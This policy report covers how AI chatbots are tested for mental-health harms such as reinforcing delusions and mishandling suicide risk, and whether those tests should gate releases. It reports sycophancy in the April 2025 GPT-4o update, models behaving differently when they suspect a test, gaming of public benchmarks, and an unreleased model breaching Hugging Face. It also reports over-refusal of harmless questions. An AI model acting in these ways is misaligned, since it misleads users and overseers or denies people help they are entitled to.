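A low score on delusions also did not guarantee a good reply in a crisis. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, showed little delusion-related behaviour, but it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies where it should have, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

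The researchers picked passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these percentages don't estimate what happens in ordinary use. This choice also makes every tested model look like an improvement. In the original logs, 86% of the selected replies showed delusion-related behaviour. When the team reran GPT-4o on the same passages, the figure fell to 50%, although GPT-4o had written most of the originals. Some of the drop is expected when the worst examples are selected and rerun. Some may be because ChatGPT had memory and system prompts that the test lacked, in which case the test understates what users encountered. The fairest measure of GPT-5.4's progress is therefore its 16% compared with GPT-4o's 50% on the rerun.

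Replaying old conversations could also make a model look worse than it is. The model continues from hundreds of messages that include another chatbot's replies, and the conversation might never have reached that point with a more careful model. Tests with simulated users avoid this problem, but few researchers have run such tests for hundreds of messages.

Developers can reduce how much a model's replies worsen over a long conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm that OpenAI published in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed fairly steady.

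### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users often fail to behave as their designers intend. In the VERA-MH validation, clinicians found the users' problems mostly realistic but rated their way of writing 3 out of 5, complaining mainly that they repeated themselves. The designers had also told some users to be open about suicidal thoughts and others to be guarded, but only 36.5% of the clinicians' ratings of openness matched these instructions. This weakens the test for guarded users, who matter most because they are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

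Clinicians may not be the best judges of whether simulated messages are realistic. They know how people talk in therapy, but Belli and colleagues point out that people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. In *Lost in Delusion*, by Aquilina and colleagues, two team members with doctoral training in clinical psychology checked whether simulated messages showed the intended distress and delusions. This check can confirm that the language model writing the messages followed its instructions, but not that real people in distress write that way.

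The largest comparison of test results with real conversations used Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put Ash through four published tests and then examined 20,000 of its conversations with users. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.

In one test covering self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash gave harmful replies to 6.2% of prompts, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. In the real conversations, the researchers looked for a different failure, giving no crisis resources to a user at risk of suicide or self-harm. They found three cases, or 0.015% of the total.

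An automated judge read every conversation with Ash four times and flagged 800 for possible risk. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists read the remaining 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts.

The judge could have missed some cases, so clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing its verdicts. They found a risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each.

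Failures were far rarer in real use than in the test, but mostly because risk was rare. Nearly every test prompt is about something dangerous, while only about 1% of Ash's conversations in the random sample were. If that 1% is right, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations contained a risk, and three failures would be 1.5% of them. That is still low, but it is a hundred times the 0.015% failure rate across all 20,000. The random sample adds little certainty, because a chatbot that failed 39% of at-risk users would still have a 5% chance of handling six in a row correctly.

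Real users also wrote in ways that test designers are unlikely to invent. One user had made up a code of shapes and colours to indicate self-harm and how urgent it was. The safety classifier did not detect the code, but the chatbot recognised it from earlier in the conversation and offered help.

The audit leaves open most questions about general assistants, whose users may raise suicide in the middle of an essay or a role play. Ash is also unusually cautious, to a degree that a general assistant could hardly copy. When the researchers asked harmless factual questions about suicide, such as which US state has the highest rate, Ash answered directly about 5% of the time, while GPT-5 always did. The audit did not cover delusions or mania, or the quality of Ash's replies beyond whether they included crisis resources.

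A developer with a general assistant can make its test results more predictive by using its own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested this approach on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across several kinds of forbidden content, the predicted rates and the rates after release correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That scale mainly reflects whether predictions have the right order of magnitude, so individual predictions could still be well off. The method beat a standard set of difficult prompts in six of nine categories, and did best where a rate changed a lot between models. Unlike most tests, it predicts how often a model will produce forbidden content, but it doesn't predict how that content affects users.

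VERA-MH, like most outside tests, covers only the model and leaves out the app's pop-ups and referrals to human staff. Transluce's comparison of apps with the models alone suggests that this omission matters less than it seems.

### What a clean result can rule out

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tests is:

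(1 − *p*)^1,000

When the true failure rate is 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a clean result therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% but not lower ones. When no failures occur, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

The next table applies the limit to the 1.2 million people a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

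| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | People affected among 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 36,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 36 |

The figure of 3,600 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. It counts people who would receive a bad reply, not people who would come to harm. It also depends on several assumptions:

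- **The tests resemble real use.** If the simulated users are harder to handle than real ones, the real rate is probably lower. If they are easier or more open about their intentions, it could be much higher.
- **The judge catches every failure.** With a judge that catches 80%, the limit rises from 3,600 people to 4,500.
- **Each person has one risky conversation a week.** With five each, and the same independent risk every time, the limit rises to about 17,900.
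- **The tests are independent.** Running 100 personas ten times each gives 1,000 conversations, but if a model always treats the same persona the same way, they are worth only 100 tests and the limit is 36,000.

Belli and colleagues recommend running VERA-MH with 100 personas and two conversations each. Even if all 200 conversations counted as independent, a perfect result would still allow a failure rate of 1.5%, or 18,000 people. Belli and colleagues estimate that the 200 conversations cost about $220 per model, so 10,000 would cost around $11,000. A large developer can easily afford this, but it is harder to write thousands of personas that differ in realistic ways.

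Release tests are good at finding common failures but poor at ruling out rare ones. A few dozen tests will reveal a model that reinforces delusions in 36% of difficult conversations, but a failure that affects one person in 10,000 will probably first appear among users.

### Models that recognise or have practised a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. The clearest figures come from outside mental health. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and checked their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed this suspicion and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the most obviously staged dangers may also be the easiest to handle safely. In one episode, DeepSeek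 reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then carried out the unsafe instruction.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident in a British government test, distinguishes two suspicions that skew results in opposite directions. A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in real life, because nobody could get hurt. In a mental health test, it might play along with a delusion as if it were fiction. A model that believes someone is checking its conduct may behave better, and might give a textbook crisis reply that a real user would never see.

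*DelusionEval* may have triggered either reaction. To protect the 18 people, the researchers replaced names with invented full names, some with professional titles that looked odd in a casual chat. They also found that the larger Qwen model's reasoning often justified its replies by treating the conversation as role play or creative writing. Real users encounter this behaviour too, so the test is not its only cause. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide because some commercial models rarely show theirs.

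A developer can also train a model on a published test, deliberately or not. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, which prevents a model from memorising them, but its 100 fictional personas are public and fixed. Belli and colleagues warn that a developer could tune a model to those personas or publish only its best run, unless someone independent checks the code and settings. A tuned model's high score would reflect its training on the personas.

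### Measuring what happens to people

All the tests described so far score text. Morrin and four co-authors argue in the journal JMIR Mental Health that text alone cannot show whether a conversation harmed someone. Two people can write nearly the same words in very different states of mind. In psychiatry, the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and someone whose thoughts seem wildly disordered may be no danger to anyone.

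The same objection applies to the experts who write the rubrics. A meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues found that clinicians' judgement of suicide risk was only slightly better than chance. If clinicians struggle to predict what will happen to patients they have met, their opinion of a chatbot's reply is uncertain evidence of how it will affect a user they have not met.

Some rubrics might reward harmful behaviour. Developers often treat an abrupt refusal as the safe response to talk of suicide, and it would pass a test that only checks for dangerous content. But people who leave psychotherapy early tend to do worse, and an unexpected disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. Morrin and co-authors accept that this does not prove that chatbot refusals cause harm, but it is a reason to measure their effect instead of assuming they are safe.

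One proposal is for researchers to ask people a few questions after a conversation, such as how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then follow up on sleep and behaviour. For severe harm, clinicians would report suspected cases, patients would donate their chat logs, and researchers would link the logs, with consent, to records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

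The British trial of warmer and colder models shows that researchers can measure effects on users. A test that scored only the models' replies would have detected the warmth, but not users' extra attachment or the lack of a measurable effect on their depression and anxiety.

People who agree to share their logs and medical records for studies of outcomes may differ from those who don't, and someone in a paranoid state may be especially unwilling. The short questions used to measure certainty also need checking, because nobody has shown that a small rise in certainty after one conversation predicts a psychotic episode months later. Developers replace models quickly, so results may arrive after most users have moved to a newer one.

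Outcome studies therefore cannot replace release tests, but they could show which tests to trust. Bentley and colleagues say they do not yet know whether VERA-MH results carry over to real conversations or to users' outcomes. A developer could check this during the A/B tests it already runs by asking volunteers in both groups the same questions over several weeks. If volunteers using the model with the better test score also slept better and were more willing to question their beliefs, the developer would have some reason to rely on the score. If the two groups did equally well, the test may measure something that matters less than its designers thought, or the volunteers may have been too few or too healthy to reveal a difference.

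## The case for and against making these tests part of release decisions

A mental health test protects users only if its result can change what a developer releases. Making these tests part of release decisions could mean that developers run them, that a bad result blocks a release, or that a government body does the testing. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is relevant to all three proposals because OpenAI checked it in several ways, released it despite some testers' doubts, and then published its reasons.

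### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the failure. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, staff tried many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model.

Part of that training is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so this signal probably pushed the model towards agreement. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they also weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

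Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers about suicide and health.

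OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. It went with the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

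OpenAI then promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an imperfect measure or a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

Six months later, OpenAI released the GPT-5.1 models even though they scored slightly worse on emotional reliance. One of them had an encouraging A/B result, but this was weak reassurance because a favourable A/B test in April had proved misleading. OpenAI has not published a cut-off score, so outsiders can't tell whether the November decision kept the promise.

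The Stanford chat logs and Transluce's tests suggest that restoring the earlier GPT-4o did not make ChatGPT safe for people with delusions. The withdrawn update stood out because it changed the model suddenly, whereas users had no older version without the model's long-standing faults to compare it to.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for making mental health tests part of release decisions has four premises.

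1. Serious psychological harm from chatbots is occurring or is likely.

A sceptic can point out that nobody has shown that chatbots raise the rate of suicide or psychosis, and that some trials found benefits. If chatbots help more people than they hurt, delaying a new one could do net harm.

A developer deciding on a release is usually choosing between the current version of a model and a corrected one, so the average effect of chatbots compared with no chatbot does not settle the decision. Uncertainty about how often harm occurs matters more when a correction is expensive or makes the model less useful, because the developer then needs to know how much harm the correction would prevent.

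2. The model's behaviour contributes to the harm, and developers can change it.

Vulnerable people may seek out whatever confirms their fears. A man who believes his neighbours are signalling to him could find agreement on an online forum if his chatbot did not provide it.

But his vulnerability and the chatbot's replies can both contribute. Kirk and colleagues found that participants randomly assigned a warmer chatbot became more attached, and in SIM-VAIL, replacing one concerning reply with a safer one improved the replies that followed. Developers can change these behaviours, since even the newest models that Transluce tested differed widely in how often they reinforced delusions. But their control is imperfect. The April update combined changes that had each seemed to be improvements, so a developer has to test the finished model as well as each change.

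3. Tests can detect the behaviour before release.

The April update is weaker evidence against this premise than it seems. OpenAI had tests, expert testers and an A/B trial, but it missed the problem largely because no release test measured sycophancy. Ordinary users noticed it within two days, which suggests that it was common, and even a modest number of test conversations will usually reveal a common failure.

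The case does show that tests find only the problems developers thought to look for. A sycophancy test added in May 2025 might not catch the next problem, so the testers' vague unease deserved more weight. Most current tests will also miss rare failures and those that appear only after hundreds of messages. The premise is sound for common behaviours that someone has already described.

4. Correcting a model after release leaves harm that could have been avoided.

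OpenAI corrected the April update within days, using evidence that only real users could provide. If developers can act that fast, perhaps they should release models, watch them closely and fix what goes wrong.

A harmful model can reach many people in a few days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI's later estimates also held that spring, about 350,000 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in an average week, and 750,000 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most would not have been harmed by a few days of flattery. But emotional reliance builds up over weeks without a burst of complaints, so a developer might not notice it for months, and if the model's weights are public, the developer can't recall it even then.

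A better objection to this premise is that holding back a new model leaves people with the old one, which may be worse. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o, so blocking GPT-5 because of a slightly worse score on something else could have left more people at risk. A sensible release rule therefore has to compare the new model with the one it would replace.

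### What puts a risk on the severe-risk list

Frontier safety frameworks already contain release rules, but only for some risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits its closest tracking to risks that meet five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI means by it | Whether psychological harm meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable path | Probably |
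| Measurable | Tests closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, because they measure replies and not effects on health |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Unknown |
| Net new | Tools available in 2021 could not produce the outcome at the same scale or cost | Disputed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | True of a death, but not of most gradual harm |

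Psychological harm could be severe enough for the list without anyone being able to show it. The worldwide suicide rate implies roughly 80,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's users. A 2.5% increase would mean 2,000 more deaths a year, which fits OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and a 2.5% decrease would save 2,000 lives. Researchers could miss either change, because a four-week trial would need more than 50 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 2.5% change in suicide attempts.

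OpenAI's thresholds also mostly concern what a model can do. For example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help with creating a known biological threat. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at this level, and requires them during development too at the "Critical" level. Capability is a poor measure of mental health risk, because any fluent model can write a sentence that confirms a delusion. Testers need to know how often a model does so when nobody is trying to misuse it.

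The framework's "research categories" are a partial precedent. They cover risks that don't meet all five criteria but could contribute to severe harm. For two of them, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and undermining safeguards, OpenAI considers both whether a model can do these things and whether it tends to. It commits to developing better measurements for research categories and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. Emotional reliance and delusion reinforcement would fit there, and OpenAI wouldn't have to claim that they resemble a biological attack.

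In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks in its safety framework. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often called for solutions across society. It said it would handle the risk through its usage rules, misuse investigations and written guidance on model behavior, and would keep studying models' effects on emotional wellbeing outside the framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped using the "low" and "medium" risk levels. The company had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk, according to Fortune (2025), which found safety experts split over the new policy.

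The sycophantic GPT-4o update reached all users ten days after the date on the new framework. Keeping persuasion on the list probably would not have stopped it. OpenAI's persuasion tests measured how well a model could change someone's mind, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with what the user already thinks.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because of hacking risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the decision in August, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a plan based on monitoring models, aligning them with human intentions and limiting what they can access. The plan does not mention psychological harm.

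A place on the list can affect how a company develops a model, as OpenAI's handling of Astra shows. After the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, which made stronger safeguards compulsory under the company's own rules. No emotional reliance score is known to have had a comparable effect.

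### What the laws and the White House accord cover

Laws on catastrophic AI risk mostly leave psychological harm out as well.

| Framework, law or agreement | What it covers | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Includes models that could greatly change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale | Mostly outside |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Outside |
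| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons or certain crimes by AI | Outside |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks, plus others that developers must look for | Possibly inside |
| White House accord | "Areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Not named |

Google DeepMind added its harmful manipulation threshold in September 2025 and classed it as a misuse risk. The threshold covers effects that build up over a series of interactions, which is how many mental health harms develop. A campaign that used a chatbot to push thousands of people towards self-harm might qualify. But a chatbot that gradually starts agreeing with one user's delusion would not, because nobody is using it to manipulate that user and the harm is far below the severe scale the threshold requires.

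California's SB 53 covers an incident that seriously injures more than 50 people only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusion does none of these. Its harms would therefore be excluded even though one faulty update could conceivably injure that many people and a lawyer might try to call the update a single incident. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that would bring it closer to California's law, so the two states exclude much the same harms.

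The EU's approach is broader. Under the AI Act, systemic risks can include foreseeable damage to public health that spreads widely, and the Code of Practice gives public mental health as an example of what developers should consider. However, the Code requires every signatory to assess only four specific risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation), and mental health is not one of them. Developers therefore have some discretion over whether to treat psychological harm from their models as a systemic risk.

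OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, covers only those four. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation mainly as influence operations and election interference. The company has set no risk levels for this category and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. That argument is reasonable for propaganda, because the damage depends on who spreads the text and to whom, but less convincing for delusion reinforcement, which testers can see in the conversation itself.

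The White House accord has the widest industry support of these documents and the least legal force. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signed text, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees the results.

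The phrase "areas like" leaves room for a company to include mental health, and sycophancy could count as an alignment problem. But the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", so if a company never set up a control for emotional reliance, the auditor could approve everything without considering it. President Trump called the deal "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which had questioned companies about chatbots' effects on children. He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*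 (2026), but did not say whether it would look at harm to users.

### Objections to a release rule

A catastrophe such as a pandemic can kill people who never agreed to any risk, and a developer may get no chance to learn from a first mistake. Psychological harm mostly affects people who chose to use the chatbot, and it happens in many separate conversations, so a developer can learn from early cases and change the model. These differences are a good reason not to respond to a poor emotional reliance score by halting development, the way OpenAI's framework would for some Critical capabilities, but they do not justify ignoring the score. The developer can respond in proportion, for example by retraining the model for a week or releasing it to fewer people at first.

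Another worry is that these tests would take staff and computing power from testing for weapons and cyber risks. The computing cost is small. At VERA-MH's prices, running 10,000 conversations for each of five major updates in a year would cost about $55,000. By comparison, OpenAI estimates that its new security monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run trained models on the work it monitors. Clinicians' time is scarcer. They have to write realistic cases, agree on rubrics and review what the automated judge flags, but they are seldom the people who would otherwise test a model's knowledge of pathogens. Limited resources are a more serious problem for small developers and for the US government's thinly funded testing centre.

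Strict tests could also make models refuse people who need help. A developer worried about a bad score can train its model to answer any mention of suicide with only a helpline number. A general assistant as cautious as Ash, which rarely gave a direct answer even to harmless factual questions about suicide, would turn away many people, including novelists and bereaved relatives. This objection is the most likely to prove right in practice, because forbidden statements are easier to count than missed chances to help. Developers can guard against this risk by also counting unnecessary refusals and unhelpful replies as failures, as DistressBench and MentalHealthBench partly do.

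The objection to governments judging conversation is strongest where clinicians disagree. A rubric for delusions has to distinguish a false belief from an unusual religious or political one. A government that wrote the rubric could use it to decide which beliefs chatbots must challenge, and a later government could change the list. The danger is much smaller for a rule against encouraging a suicidal person to die. A government could also require developers to have a test and follow their own rules, without prescribing what models say about contested beliefs.

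Some critics would test the product instead of the model. OpenAI's first fix for the April update was a change to the system prompt. A test of the model alone would have missed that change, and would also miss a prompt that made things worse. But one model can serve many companies' apps, and an open-weight model has no single product to test. A developer should test the model before supplying it to others, and whoever runs an app should test the app, including after a significant change to its prompt or memory.

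### Running tests, blocking releases and government testing

Developers have strong reasons to run these tests. The tests are inexpensive to run, detect common failures, and help developers decide what to fix, even if the results never block a release. Uncertainty about how much harm chatbots cause barely weakens these reasons. An experienced clinician might reject half of a test's scoring rubric and still would want to know if a model confirmed delusions in a third of difficult conversations.

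A test result should block a release only if the behaviour tested is serious, clinicians largely agree that it is bad, and the test is accurate enough that a failure is unlikely to be due to chance. Encouraging suicide meets these conditions. So does frequent confirmation of dangerous delusions, at least when the belief is clearly false. A small drop in an emotional reliance score doesn't, because researchers don't yet know how such a drop affects users. Such a drop is a better reason for a slower release and closer study.

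Competition is a reason to set the rule in advance. Users liked the sycophantic model in the A/B test, so a company that holds back a warm, agreeable model may lose customers to a rival that releases one. OpenAI's framework has a provision for similar pressure over severe risks. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it says so publicly, remains more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. A mental health rule could have the same conditions. Without a rule, the people deciding will usually have to weigh firm evidence that users like the model against tentative evidence that it could harm them, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

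The case for government testing is the weakest of the three at present, at least in the United States. The federal centre works on national security with little money, and its classified knowledge is of no obvious use in judging a conversation about grief. In principle, it could add mental health tests to the voluntary process that already gives the government access to some models before a wider release. But according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), that access is for finding cybersecurity threats.

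The worry behind the proposal is still sound, because a company that wants to launch a model has a motive to interpret its own results generously. Outside specialists could add some independence without a government rubric. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. One of them, Transluce, already has a large mental health test. Giving such a group a say in release decisions would go further than letting it report its findings.

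### What a release threshold could look like

A release threshold is a test result, set in advance, that stops or changes a release, and it needs to be specific. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's standard for safeguards against misuse leaves it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A promise to "sufficiently minimize" delusion reinforcement would be unclear in the same way.

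The numbers in the following example are illustrative. It uses difficult simulated users, except in the last row, which uses ordinary requests.

| Behaviour | Result that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or helping with suicide | The developer can't show that the rate is below 0.1% | Hold the release, retrain and retest |
| Confirming a dangerous delusion | Rate above 5%, or clearly worse than the current model | Hold the release, retrain and retest |
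| Pressing a lonely user to stay, or disparaging their friends | Clearly worse than the current model | Release to a small group and follow up for several weeks |
| Refusing a harmless request about suicide, grief or illness | Rate above 5%, or clearly worse than the current model | Hold the release, retrain and retest |

A 5% ceiling for delusions seems achievable with existing models. Transluce's best result was about 2%, and both commercial models in *Lost in Delusion* stayed below 5%. A developer would still have to set the figure for its own test.

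For suicide, a rule that forbids even one failure seems natural but works badly. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations on average, a developer that runs 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, and one that runs 10,000 has a 63% chance. The rule would penalise the more careful developer. It is better to require evidence that the rate is below a limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need roughly this many independent conversations:

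| Failures found | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

Under this rule, a good model is more likely to pass if the developer runs more tests. The developer has to choose the number of tests beforehand, because a developer who kept testing until the results looked good could eventually pass a bad model. Clinicians would also need to check a sample of the conversations that the automated judge passed, since the judge can miss failures.

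"Clearly worse" needs a definition too. Suppose the current model confirms delusions in 5% of conversations and the new one in 7%. With 1,000 conversations each, that is 50 failures against 70, and the difference falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. With 4,000 each, the difference is 200 against 280, which is very unlikely to be chance. A developer that wanted to avoid blocking a release could run a small test, so the rule has to specify the sample size.

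Using many measures creates the opposite problem. If a developer checks ten behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model no worse than its predecessor has a 40% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95^10). Requiring the same failure again in a fresh set of conversations reduces that to about 2.5%, assuming the results are independent. OpenAI's framework has a similar two-step process for weapons and hacking risks. Automated tests have thresholds fixed in advance, and the company's Safety Advisory Group can order a deeper investigation by experts before recommending a decision. Clinicians could do that investigation for mental health.

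The fixed ceiling keeps small declines from adding up to a large one, which comparison with the previous model alone would allow. If the only rule were that each release could be up to one percentage point worse than the last, five updates in a year could take a model from 5% to 10%.

The rule also needs exceptions. A developer might reasonably release a model that fails the delusion test by a point if the model it replaces is much more dangerous in a suicidal crisis. The developer could present its reasons as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as a goal for the company's largest training runs and acknowledges that AI safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation.

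Finally, the rule should cover problems that testers notice but no test measures. If two expert testers independently report that a model seems wrong, the developer could delay the launch until someone has identified what they noticed and tested for it. In April 2025, that might have meant a few days of sycophancy tests before the update was released beyond the A/B trial.

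## What developers disclose and what outsiders need to check it

A release rule protects users better if people outside the company can tell whether the company followed it. Outsiders now rely mostly on the companies' own system cards. These have become more detailed since 2025, but readers usually can't repeat the mental health tests in them or check the scoring.

### OpenAI's scores from October 2025

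On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. On 27 October, it published test results in the three-page *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the update with the 15 August version. The last column below is calculated from OpenAI's scores.

| Test | August score | October score | Fall in failures |
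|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis or mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

OpenAI reports a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of replies in which an automated judge found nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. On the mental health test, the judge found forbidden content in about 73% of the August model's replies and about 7% of the October model's. A reply that merely avoids forbidden content counts the same as one that helps the user.

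OpenAI's two new baseline tests, on mental health and emotional reliance, draw on cases that its existing models had handled badly, as its other baseline tests do. The 73% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed most users who had delusions.

A test built this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, but share only 50 of those failures. If testers keep only the 100 conversations that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 50%, although the two are equally good. OpenAI doesn't specify which models' failures it used, so a reader can't tell how much of the rise comes from this effect. A real improvement is still likely, because the rise is so large and because Transluce, using its own simulated users, also found that newer models reinforced delusions much less than older ones.

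The judge applies OpenAI's own policies, and the addendum has no figures on how often clinicians agree with the judge. If the judge missed one forbidden reply in five, the October model's true failure rate on the mental health test would be about 9% instead of 7%. It would be a bigger problem if OpenAI had used a similar judge in training, because the model could have learned to write replies that this judge passes. OpenAI doesn't say in the addendum whether it did.

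The addendum also leaves out the number and length of the conversations, the wording of the policies and the margins of error. A score of 0.926 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 100 conversations and 1.6 points with 1,000. The rise from 0.273 is much larger than either margin. But a reader needs the margin to interpret a small change, such as the slight drop in emotional reliance scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.1 two weeks later.

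OpenAI's summaries are hard to match to the table. In the addendum's introduction, OpenAI says that responses falling short of its desired behaviour dropped by 65% to 80%. None of the four rows shows a drop in that range, so the figure seems to come from a different measurement. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* quotes OpenAI's public description of the new model as "92% compliant with our desired behaviors" on psychosis and mania, up from 27%. These look like the table's scores with the decimals cut off. But a reply without forbidden content isn't necessarily the reply OpenAI wants, so OpenAI is claiming more than the metric measures. Its public figures for suicide and self-harm, 77% and 91%, match neither self-harm row.

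Both new tests came too late for the August launch, and OpenAI ran them on the August model afterwards. The score of 0.273 therefore could not have delayed the release of that model, which people used for seven weeks. OpenAI was candid in publishing such a low score, but that score also makes the update look better by comparison.

### How later cards compare

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) replaces the "not_unsafe" metric with a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI runs these tests without the product's safeguards to see how the model behaves by itself. It also tests conversations about self-harm in which the user's intent is clear only from the whole conversation. It runs these again with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Unlike the 2025 addendum, the card also covers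 unnecessary refusals.

OpenAI runs separate tests for users under 18, with its protections for teenagers switched on. The tests cover six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six.

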